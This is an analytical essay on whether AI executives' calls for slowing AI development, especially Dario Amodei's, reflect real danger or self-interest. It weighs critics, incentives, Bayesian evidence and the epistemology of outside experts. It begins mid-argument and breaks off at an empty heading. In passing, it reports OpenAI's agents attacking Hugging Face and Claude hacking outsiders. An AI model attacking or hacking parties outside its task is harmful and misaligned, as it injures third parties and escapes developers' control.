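Finally, a warning can serve as advertising, since a model that could be dangerous must also be powerful. This works even if no government acts on the warning.

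### Who would gain from which restriction

Leading labs would not gain from every restriction. The table is based on audits that apply only to the largest developers, licensing for anyone who trains or releases a powerful model, a slowdown that the leading labs agree to with government backing, and a ban on training anything more capable than today's best models.

| | Leading labs | Followers | Open-model developers | Chip makers | Academics |
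|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Gain slightly if rivals struggle with the cost; otherwise lose slightly | Lose if large enough to need audits, since they pay from smaller revenues | Unaffected if small; lose if large | Little change | Gain evaluation work and published findings |
| Licensing | Gain if they get licences easily and newcomers don't | Lose time and legal fees | Lose most, since nobody can recall a downloaded model | Lose some buyers | Lose if they release powerful models |
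| Compute caps | Lose, because they reach the cap first, though they save money | Gain time to catch up | Gain time to catch up | Lose large orders | Gain, because industry stops pulling ahead |
| Coordinated slowdown | Gain from lower spending and a safer lead; lose if outsiders ignore it | Lose if bound by it; gain if left out | Gain if left out | Lose orders | Gain time to study existing models |
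| Ban | Lose the growth investors paid for | Gain until they reach the limit | Gain at first, then run out of new methods to copy | Lose most | Mixed: more influence, fewer grants and jobs |

Investors' first reactions fit parts of the table. On the Monday after Amodei's essay, Nvidia's shares fell 3 per cent, and Micron, Intel and SK Hynix fell more than 5 per cent, according to the Greek news site Dnews. Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta rose on a bad day for technology shares. Investors apparently expected a slowdown to hurt the companies that sell equipment for AI and to save money for those that buy it. Anthropic and OpenAI had no listed shares at the time, so there was no direct market measure of how investors expected a slowdown to affect them.

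The accusation of self-interest is therefore stronger against an executive who asks for licensing or a coordinated slowdown than against one who asks for a compute cap. In his second essay, of 30 November, Amodei says he would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safety improvements than cap compute, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. His preferred policy is close to licensing. He has a respectable reason for it, which is that the computing power needed for a dangerous model will probably fall, making a fixed cap out of date. But a leading lab with a large safety department would also find this policy easier to accept than a cap.

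### What Amodei asked for and how people reacted

According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the US law firm Holland & Knight, Amodei had two reasons for acting now: OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and AI's growing role in building AI left less time between models for safety research. Embedded evaluators were the only step he proposed that didn't need anyone else's agreement. The limits agreed between companies in democratic countries might cover computing power, the kinds of training they do and the use of AI to improve AI. According to The New Indian Express, agreements with China would come in four stages, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

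US courts treat an agreement between competitors to restrict output as automatically illegal if it has no other purpose, and Holland & Knight warns that they could see an agreement between AI companies to slow development this way. Amodei acknowledged the problem and asked for government mediation or a waiver of antitrust law. His critics took this as a confession, but companies that sincerely wanted to slow down together would face the same law and have good reason to ask for the same help.

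Altman committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators within a day, and Elon Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis also supported the essay. President Trump called the fear of AI a hoax and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Stigler's theory suggests that they seek regulation they expect to survive. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The US and Chinese governments also have a stake, since both want to lead in AI.

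### The accusers and their stakes

Before Amodei's essay, critics had already accused AI companies of exaggerating danger to win favorable rules. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI and were stoking fears of extinction to get rules that would damage it. Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies, and new companies benefit from cheap open models. The same month, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying to capture the regulation of AI. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving away its own models and would have been hurt by rules against doing so.

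David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Five months earlier he had called loss of control and mass unemployment legitimate worries, but said Anthropic inflated them to get headlines. His firm invests in technology start-ups, which would bear some of the costs of regulation, and he was defending the policy of an administration that opposed state AI laws.

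In August 2026, Sacks attacked a plan for an industry-funded regulator that he said Amodei and Hassabis were behind. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers wait in line for licences, and predicted that models would wait for approval while China won. But a queue that delayed every new model would hurt Anthropic as much as anyone, and more than companies with nothing ready to test. Anthropic would gain only if its models were approved faster than other companies' models.

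After Amodei's September essay, Sacks told AI companies to stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended so they could "form a cartel", according to Townhall.

The investor Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, called the executives' appeals self-serving. Dnews gives his four reasons:

1. Chatbots will not become AGI, so there is nothing to slow down.
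2. Competitors are catching up fast, and a slowdown would help the companies in front.
3. Companies about to list their shares need publicity, and claiming to be dangerously powerful provides it.
4. Growth is slowing anyway, and executives can present this as a choice as planned share listings are pushed back.

The first reason is about AI, and it would be a poor defence of inaction even if it were right. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face without being AGI. The second reason is sound if the slowdown also binds competitors, because a slowdown that left them free to carry on would help them catch up.

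The third reason has some support in how companies talk about their products, but it cannot explain Amodei's whole record. He recommended testing and auditing to a Senate committee in 2023, long before Anthropic's listing, and published his second essay eleven days after it. Anthropic's shares rose 5 per cent on the day the essay came out, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*, so its warnings evidently hadn't scared investors off. But the essay also said Claude was helping Anthropic replace software it had been buying from other companies, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell as a result. Investors may have liked that part more than the warnings.

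The fourth reason fits OpenAI, which postponed its listing, better than Anthropic, which went ahead.

Ren (2025) reports in *Does Michael Burry Get Value Investing... or AI?* that Burry's fund bought options that would gain value if Nvidia's or Palantir's shares fell. In July 2026 he bet against Micron at $1,051.87 a share, according to Miami Herald's *Michael Burry has AI valuation concerns*. His claim that AI has limited prospects would help those bets if investors believed him. His opposition to a slowdown is harder to explain by self-interest, since Micron's shares fell when the executives called for one.

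Nvidia's Jensen Huang told AI companies in September to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). He said they should wait to release products until they knew they were safe, and that no new regulation was necessary. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia, besides selling chips, has stakes in many AI companies and has agreed to support some firms that rent out computing power. It also bought Hugging Face for about $13 billion, which gives it an interest in open models. Huang's advice on release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the agents involved.

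LeCun reminded people that in 2019 Amodei had worried about the release of GPT-2, a much weaker model. "Everyone should make fun of them now," he wrote. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until 2020, thinks companies talk about extinction to avoid discussing actual harms such as autonomous weapons. LeCun has since left Meta to start a company that builds a different kind of AI, and would gain if investors lost interest in language models. Gebru founded an institute that studies AI's present harms, so her work would get more attention if the public worried less about extinction.

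LeCun's example undermines the idea that Amodei warns to sell shares, because Anthropic did not exist in 2019. But it gives listeners another reason for caution, which is that someone who has warned about models since GPT-2 might well be warning now whether or not today's models are dangerous.

### Why a sincere company might refuse to slow down alone

The usual reply to these accusations is that companies in a race cannot safely slow down alone. Suppose two labs each rate the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Each gives a 4 to racing while the other slows, a 3 to both slowing, a 2 to both racing, and a 1 to slowing while the other races. Each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 2, even though both would sincerely prefer an enforced agreement that gave them 3. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

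The labs may be in a less difficult position than a prisoner's dilemma. The New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which, under some conditions, both sides would rather pause than win the race, but each fears that the other will take advantage. Reliable checks might be enough to stop that kind of race, because neither side wants to cheat once it knows the other has paused. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side still wants to cheat, so an agreement also needs penalties.

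The reply shows only that Amodei could be sincere. A company interested solely in profit could give the same ratings, because slowing together would save it money and slowing alone would lose it customers. Whether it cared about safety or profit, a company would ask for a binding agreement and refuse to slow down without one. Its motive should show in the terms it accepts. A company worried about safety would want strict outside checks and rules that hold back whoever is ahead, while one worried about profit would prefer weak checks, protection from lawsuits and rules that hold back whoever is behind.

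Several of Amodei's proposals would hold Anthropic back more than most companies. In his second essay he asks for a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, except for safety work. A regulator could extend the wait. The rule would most slow companies that rely heavily on AI for research, and by Anthropic's own measure Claude now leads about a quarter of its AI development work. A company whose models did not advance the frontier might never have to wait.

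Anthropic's proposed rules would exempt most start-ups, contrary to what some critics say. Its June 2026 framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But a company that grew past these thresholds would face the full cost of complying just as it became a serious competitor. Anthropic also wants to eventually replace the computing threshold with one based on capability, which could bring in smaller companies and developers of open models as capable models become cheaper to train.

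The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam sees the exemption as a trap. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) paraphrases him as arguing that rules aimed only at labs with many lawyers let those labs write the rules and "close the club behind them". His stronger objection is that Amodei wrote at length about making AI behave as intended, but not about how to control the officials who would have the power to stop it.

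### What Anthropic has done alone

Il Foglio takes Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators seriously because it costs money, exposes secrets and limits what managers can do. It treats the September essay's other proposals as demands because they would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

By 15 October, Anthropic had given six METR employees desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers published, though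 Anthropic had become more open during the talks. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest tier need approval to publish.

This commitment reduces Anthropic's privacy but barely slows it down, and it was less of a disadvantage once OpenAI had promised the same. So it is decent evidence that Amodei wants outsiders to see the risks, but only weak evidence that he would give up a lead to reduce them.

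In November Amodei announced steps that do slow Anthropic down. The company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its security and safety work wasn't ready. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow. It also began a trial in which a new model that advances the frontier can't be used to develop later models for 14 days. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

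Anthropic had released two new frontier models in November, before the announcement. It continued smaller research projects during the delay, and Amodei described its steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the next model would have been ready to train in November, though METR's staff inside the company might know. The 14-day trial is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone.

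### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for its own conduct, once gave many people the impression that the company would stop developing AI if it could not make its models safe enough, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened this commitment by replacing the policy with a version that no longer contains a firm promise to stop alone.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who takes "significant responsibility" for the change notes that the old policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise its main commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee accepts that Anthropic was to blame for the impression that it had bound itself. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust* is more critical. It argues that Anthropic has replaced hard limits with arguments that Anthropic finds reasonable,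 though it considers dropping the commitments openly more honest than breaking them silently.

The change fits the reply about races, since both assume that stopping alone achieves little. But it also removed the best evidence that Anthropic would make a large sacrifice. If a company had promised to stop alone and still asked for a law to make everyone stop, critics would have struggled to accuse it of using the law against its rivals. After February, outsiders had to rely for evidence on smaller acts such as the six-week delay.

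If competitors are the real obstacle, Anthropic should support a law that restores the old promise for every frontier developer. Amodei's second essay comes close, since it proposes letting the authorities block the training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Amodei still opposes a general pause, and thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he doesn't say whether he would support one that included every relevant party. An answer would help, because competition would not be an excuse for opposing such a pause.

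### The lobbying record

A draft law shows what a company wants more exactly than an essay does, because an essay commits its author to very little. Before its share listing, Anthropic gave Congress a draft bill, which leaked. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, criticised it for overriding significant parts of state law and for making it extremely hard for the federal government to stop a company from developing or using a model. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi thought the bill was not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so many state rules.

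One would expect these terms from a company that wanted protection. Calvin also pointed to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that a faulty set-up best explained incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic later retreated from the letter. Amodei replied to Calvin at length and accepted that the company could have handled the bill and the letter better.

The November essay differs from the bill. Amodei writes that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. The point about lawsuits addresses Townhall's criticism that the September essay did not mention liability, and the fear in Il Foglio that official approval would become a defence in court. Amodei may have listened to his critics, and he may also have been preparing for the Democrats to take control of Congress in January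 2027, when stricter laws would become more likely. The next bill that Anthropic supports will be better evidence than either essay.

Some of Anthropic's earlier actions are also hard to explain by profit alone. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei says that the company argued for a stronger version of California's 2025 transparency law than the one that passed, at a time when regulation was unpopular, and that it refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control. He also says it had models as capable as Claude Mythos in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, probably giving up much of a lead of several months. He admits that a cynic could find a hidden motive for each item on his list. Anthropic's support for limits on selling chips to China is the easiest to suspect, because Chinese companies make some of the cheapest rivals to its models.

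In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models, citing security concerns that it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The same month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. A company planning to capture its regulator would want a government it could rely on, and one that restricts models for undefined reasons gives a company little reason to expect that it could control a stronger regulator.

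OpenAI and Google signed a letter that Huang sent to Washington in July, opposing restrictions on models that anyone can download. Two months later, however, their leaders supported Amodei's call for pacing. This is some evidence against the theory that the leading labs want regulation mainly to get rid of open models, though they gave up little by signing the letter.

### How much such a warning is worth

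Suppose an executive would warn of danger with a probability of 0.6 if it were real and 0.5 if it were not, because the warning brings publicity and possibly rules that help the executive's company. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2. For a listener who began with a 20 per cent estimate, the warning raises the odds of danger from 0.25 to 0.3, which is a probability of 23 per cent. In the earlier example, the same warning from the expert with much to lose raised the estimate to 71 per cent.

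The accusers are therefore right that an executive's warning may be weak evidence by itself, but that doesn't support Burry's conclusion that there is nothing to fear.

An executive's later actions can be stronger evidence than the warning. Suppose that, after such a warning, a company would delay its next model with a probability of 0.3 if the danger were real and 0.15 if it were not. The delay doubles the odds that the danger is real from 0.3 to 0.6, which raises the estimated probability to 38 per cent. These figures are invented, and someone who thinks the six-week delay was mostly for show would use probabilities with a ratio much closer to 1.

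### What safety organisations stand to gain

Safety organisations, which already depend partly on public concern for their grants, could gain from the rules they support. A law requiring outside evaluators would give some of them more work and authority. METR would be an obvious candidate for this work, which can pay well. Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic says its evaluators should own no shares in it and not depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without this contract, but the managers responsible for the contract would not want to lose it.

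METR says that it takes no money from AI companies. Critics reply that its funders are too close to Anthropic. The American Conservative says that some of METR's money comes from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found that funder, has since joined Anthropic, and his wife is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. Townhall reports that the first three accounts to spread Coxon's resignation thread belong to people who run groups funded by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That fund directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. Townhall also says that Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor, has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy.

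Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) goes much further and claims that Anthropic and its associates directly control the institutions that would regulate AI. The ties these critics list don't show such control. A shared funder gives people a reason to be friendly, but it doesn't let Anthropic decide what METR writes. The critics also write for conservative opinion outlets that oppose most of Amodei's proposals, and they seldom apply the same test to the investors who fund opposition to regulation.

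These ties could still bias safety organisations in two opposite directions. Their need for public concern may lead them to exaggerate the danger, while having friends, funders and possible future employers at Anthropic gives them a reason to treat the company leniently, for example by approving its risk reports or preferring outside checks to a ban. Campaigners who want to stop AGI have long complained of this leniency, and say that colleagues who privately want a halt have publicly supported the companies' milder policies.

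METR's record does not clearly fit either bias. It investigated the OpenAI attack and published details that embarrassed the company, which alarmed the public but also helped Anthropic's case for restrictions. According to thezvi, METR questioned the methods of one risk report but agreed that the risk was low, which would not be expected of an organisation that depended on public alarm. The day before Anthropic announced METR's access, METR also proposed two measures that are not especially convenient for developers: allowing private interviews with staff and disclosing the limits on what evaluators could see.

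Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators. An evaluator who expects to be chosen again may soften a report without noticing, as the auditors in Moore and colleagues' experiments may have done. Il Foglio suggests that companies should pay for audits but that an independent process should pick the auditor. Evaluators would then have less reason to please Anthropic, but they would still benefit from a law that required more evaluation.

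## Experts from other fields as advocates

Evaluators who depend on AI companies may soften their reports, and campaigners whose grants depend on alarm may exaggerate. One way around both problems is to listen to *outside experts*, people with recognised expertise in a field other than AI. The case for trusting them runs like this:

1. Outside experts lose less than AI researchers if governments restrict AI.
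2. Their judgment about restrictions is therefore less distorted.
3. They therefore deserve more trust when they say whether AI needs restricting.

Experts from other fields usually have little to lose from restrictions on AI development. A cardiologist or a historian rarely has unvested shares in a frontier developer or a reputation that depends on larger models working well. But some outsiders would gain from a restriction, such as an actor whose voice an AI system can copy, and a possible gain can distort judgment as much as a possible loss.

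People with little at stake are probably less biased, on average, than people with a lot at stake, but they can still be biased. In experiments by Moore and colleagues, agents paid a flat fee still leaned towards the side they represented. A doctor who has campaigned against nuclear weapons for twenty years may be quick to see AI as another weapon, even with no money involved.

An unbiased person's warning isn't necessarily better evidence than a biased person's, because the unbiased person may know very little. Suppose an outside expert can't tell whether AI is dangerous, and would sign a warning with a probability of 0.5 either way. Her signature has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it provides no evidence of danger. An engineer whose shares make him reluctant to sign, but who would still be more likely to sign if AI were dangerous, provides some evidence when he signs.

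Outside experts can study AI, but they often get their facts from insiders. An article on AGI in BJGP Life, a website for British family doctors, supports its warning partly by citing the 2023 extinction statement, which it describes as signed by "many technology leaders". If those leaders had exaggerated the danger to advertise their products, the doctors would have passed on the exaggeration in good faith.

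### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, when the layperson can't judge the question directly. He discusses five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what third parties think of their competence, including their degrees and other credentials
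- their interests and biases
- their past record of being right

Laypeople can't check most of the technical statements in an expert's argument. But they can notice when one expert always has an answer to the other's points and the other never does, which Goldman accepts as a sign of greater knowledge. He warns against relying on quick, polished delivery, which people can learn from a coach. An outside expert debating an engineer about whether a company can control its models would often lack answers and seem less knowledgeable, because she wouldn't know the technical objections.

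Goldman's treatment of agreement matters most for joint letters. When a second expert agrees with a first, the likelihood ratio for the two together is:

ratio for the first expert × (chance the second agrees with the first if the claim is true ÷ chance the second agrees with the first if it is false)

In the earlier example, a neutral expert's warning, with a ratio of 3, raised a listener's estimate of the danger from 20 to 43 per cent. Suppose the expert is an AI researcher and an economist then agrees with him. If she had a 0.8 probability of agreeing whether or not he was right, the fraction in brackets is 1, and the estimate stays at 43 per cent, even if a thousand more people like her agree. If she checked his reasoning, and had a 0.8 probability of agreeing if he was right but only 0.4 if he was wrong, the fraction is 2. The combined ratio is then 6, and the estimate rises to 60 per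 cent.

Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement is no further evidence that he is right. Someone who agrees with him only 40 per cent of the time also adds nothing if she is as likely to agree when he is wrong as when he is right. Her opinion adds something if she has evidence of her own, or if she has looked for flaws in his reasons that he might have missed.

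Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs as evidence that interests can bias experts. The study found that 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may have picked better drugs to study. Goldman concludes that if a layperson has strong evidence of bias in one expert, none in the other, and no other reason to prefer either, they should trust the unbiased one more.

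A difference in interests is a good way to choose between two equally qualified people, but it can't make up for one of them not knowing the subject. When an AI researcher and an outside expert disagree about AI, they are seldom equally qualified, because the researcher usually knows more.

Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares. For example, a research community might habitually overstate its findings to attract funding, and a layperson who asked other members would hear the same overstatement from all of them. This is a better argument for outside experts than that they have less to lose. If most AI researchers wanted larger models to be safe, someone trained in another field might be the first to notice that the researchers were demanding too little evidence of safety.

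He thinks track records may be the best evidence, because laypeople can often check a prediction later that they couldn't have made. Only an astronomer can predict today that an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether it happens. Most outside experts have no record of predictions about AI. Some AI researchers do, though nobody has a record of correctly predicting AI catastrophes.

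*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic, and argues that evidence of this kind won't reliably lead laypeople to better-justified judgments. That may be true when they have to choose between two well-qualified experts who disagree. Goldman's tests seem more useful for deciding which opinions to discount, such as that of someone who adds their name to a letter with many signatures and has read nothing else on the subject.

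### Experts who leave their own field

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers ran trials and found no such effects, and Pauling accused them of fraud. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) uses him as an example of an expert who passes judgment in a field where he lacks competence. Ballantyne adds that vitamin C manufacturers paid for his promotion of the vitamin, so Pauling had a conflict of interest even though he was an outsider to medicine.

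The philosopher Ballantyne defines expertise as having enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Many questions need evidence or skills from several fields, and he calls these *hybridised questions*. His example is what killed the dinosaurs, a question that draws on palaeontology, geology and climate science, among other fields. Whether to restrict AI is also a hybridised question. Experts who know they lack some of the evidence or skills it requires have a reason to be less confident, unless they can defend themselves in one of three ways.

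Experts who speak outside their own field can defend doing so by claiming that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, as an astronomer might say of astrology. They can hardly say that about computer science when the question is whether people can control AI. They can also claim that their own field's evidence settles the matter, but if it did, the debate would probably be over. Or they can claim that their skills transfer. Ballantyne expects this last defence to be the most common, and he tests it against research in psychology.

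In one study Ballantyne describes, Samuel Wineburg (1991) gave historians and high-school students inconsistent documents about a battle in the American Revolution. Historians who specialised in other periods did worse than specialists in American history, but much better than the students, because all the historians knew how to question a witness's point of view. A specialist in nuclear treaties who studies AI treaties may be like a historian of another period. If she judged whether a training method would make a model obedient, she would be closer to the students. Ballantyne also points out that people who lack knowledge tend not to notice the lack, so experts who judge questions outside their field often feel sure of themselves.

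AI researchers also speak outside their expertise when they forecast AI's progress. Grace and colleagues say the people they surveyed are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that affect progress. The answers support this. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the same chance for the automation of every occupation at 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the dates should have been much closer together. The wording of the question also made a large difference. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put the 50 per cent point for machines outperforming people at every task 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away.

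An engineer who says that a pause would ruin the economy may be speaking outside their expertise just as much as a bishop who says that nobody could control AGI.

In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith of Noahpinion asks who gets to draw the boundaries between fields, and complains that Ballantyne neglects the benefits of crossing them. This is a serious worry in AI, because if AI researchers decided who was qualified to discuss restrictions, they could exclude people whose advice might cost them money. Ballantyne can reply that he objects only to confident answers and is happy for outsiders to investigate. But legislators have to vote whether or not anyone is entitled to be confident, and if modest outsiders stayed silent, they would leave the decision to insiders.

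Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers, experts who make judgments outside their own field, have the skills and evidence they need more often than most philosophers have recognised. They add that a trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer. This is hard in AI because an outsider who wants to defer to a Turing Award winner can choose Hinton, who fears that AI could cause human extinction, or LeCun, who mocks the idea.

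Ballantyne suggests two more practical remedies. An outsider can work with someone from the other field who will test her answer and point out its errors. She can also make her claim conditional. For example, a public-health specialist can say that if computer scientists are right about the chance of losing control of AGI, the risk is far larger than those governments accept from drugs, and they should not accept it. She is an authority on that comparison and leaves estimating the chance to others. Newspapers may be less interested in a conditional warning.

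### Outsiders who learn the language

Some outsiders know a field well without having worked in it. The sociologists Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, distinguish *contributory expertise*, enough to do a field's work, from *interactional expertise*, enough to discuss the work properly with those who do it. Harry Collins has interactional expertise himself. He spent years among physicists looking for gravitational waves, and a review in American Scientist says he can pass for an expert in conversation, although he couldn't perform the experiments or work through the mathematics.

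People can also have contributory expertise without credentials. Collins and Evans re-examine Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, where radioactive fallout from Chernobyl landed on the hills in 1986. Government scientists advised the farmers without finding out what they knew about grazing and hill farming, and some of the advice was useless. The equivalent in AI might be the teachers and nurses who use AI systems every day and see mistakes that developers don't.

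Selinger and Mix object in *On interactional expertise* (2004) that Collins puts activists, critics and journalists on the same level. They have a point, since a campaigner who has learned the vocabulary may sound as fluent as a reporter who has questioned AI researchers for ten years. A better test than fluency is whether AI researchers who disagree with the speaker still think the speaker has described the disagreement correctly.

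Interactional expertise would address the complaint that outside experts know too little. But people acquire it by spending years with insiders, and in that time they may befriend them, adopt their assumptions, and lose much of their independence.

### Which field can judge which claim

A person who calls for a restriction on AI is usually making several claims at once, and no single field covers them all.

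| Claim | People best placed to judge it | What they still need from others |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems can do, or soon will do, something dangerous | AI researchers and evaluators, with specialists in the task itself | Access to unreleased models |
| Developers can't reliably control them | AI safety and computer-security researchers | Evidence from inside the companies |
| The economic effects will be harmful | Economists | A forecast of what AI will be able to do |
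| Governments could enforce the restriction | Arms-control specialists, lawyers and chip engineers | Advice on which activities matter and how to detect them |
| The risk is too high to accept | Citizens and their representatives | Honest estimates of the risk and the benefits |

Outside experts can help assess even claims about what AI can do. If an engineer reports that a model gives detailed instructions for growing a virus, a virologist still has to judge whether they would work.

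Economists are the right people to ask about wages and growth, but they disagree about whether governments should steer AI. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement asking policymakers to act now to steer AI towards complementing people, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). In Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution replies that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and is glad that nobody steered the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who won the economics Nobel in 2024, defends the statement, arguing that companies pursuing AGI are in effect trying to displace people from meaningful work. Both men are judging a question in their own field, so a layperson can reasonably conclude that economics doesn't settle it.

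AI researchers often speak about enforcement, which is usually outside their expertise. Andrew Lensen, who teaches AI at Victoria University of Wellington, told New Zealand's Science Media Centre that he would love a global agreement to slow down but finds it hard to imagine in current politics. In *Should we put the brakes on AI?*, Tribe (2026) quotes him as saying that countries protected the ozone layer because there was a clear alternative to the harmful chemicals and action cost much less, but that they missed the Paris Agreement's aim on global warming. His comparison with these two environmental treaties is sensible, but it does not depend on his knowledge of AI. A specialist in treaties would also want to know whether inspectors could count advanced chips or detect a large training run.

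Nobody is an expert on how much risk other people should accept. Collins and Evans want to separate expertise from political rights, and the separation matters most here. Suppose every specialist agreed that a project had a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone and a good chance of curing most cancers. The specialists would have no more right than anyone else to decide whether to go ahead. Philosophers and risk analysts can point out inconsistencies, such as accepting a risk from AI companies that nobody would accept from an airline, but they can't make the decision for the public.

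### The superintelligence statement

The October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence attracted far more signatories from outside AI than earlier AI letters had. The Decoder counted more than 1,000 experts and public figures around the launch, and the Future of Life Institute later listed 134,015 signatures. In a newsletter, the Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. By Goldman's reasoning, that breadth is evidence of danger only if people in different fields formed their views at least partly independently.

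Some advocates from other fields plainly rely on the judgment of AI insiders. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, as saying that when AI researchers warn of extinction and technology leaders build bunkers, "prudence demands we listen". Beall is open about this reliance and may be right to defer to insiders, but his signature shouldn't further persuade anyone who has already counted the insiders' signatures.

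Other signatories also have relevant knowledge. Acemoglu can speak about displaced workers. Mike Mullen, formerly the most senior US military officer, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, know how governments respond to rivals' weapons. Beatrice Fihn led the campaign that won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Jon Wolfsthal worked on arms control in Obama's White House. These four could have addressed one of the main objections to a prohibition on superintelligence, that no one could enforce it. But in the remarks Hardin quotes, Wolfsthal talks about whether people could keep control of AGI, which is a question for computer scientists.

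The organisers advertised five Nobel laureates, including Hinton, Acemoglu and Fihn. The other two, Frank Wilczek and John Mather, won their prizes for physics. They can follow technical arguments better than most people, so they resemble Wineburg's historians of other periods, but a physics prize doesn't show that the winner knows machine learning.

The actor Stephen Fry was wrong to say that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that nobody could understand or control. Hardin defines superintelligence by what it can do, and researchers disagree about whether people could control such a system.

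The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti and the former Irish president Mary Robinson had more standing when they spoke about what humanity should be willing to risk. They represent or advise many people who are entitled to a say in that decision, though they have no special right to make it themselves. The same goes for Fry and Prince Harry, who signed as citizens with large audiences.

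The two conditions for lifting the prohibition, scientific consensus and public support, partly follow this division of labour. The signatories left control to scientists and acceptable risk to everyone, but they didn't say which scientists would count. If only AI researchers counted, people who might profit from lifting the prohibition would help decide when to lift it. If physicists and biologists counted too, many of those deciding would be judging outside their own fields.

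### Doctors on AI

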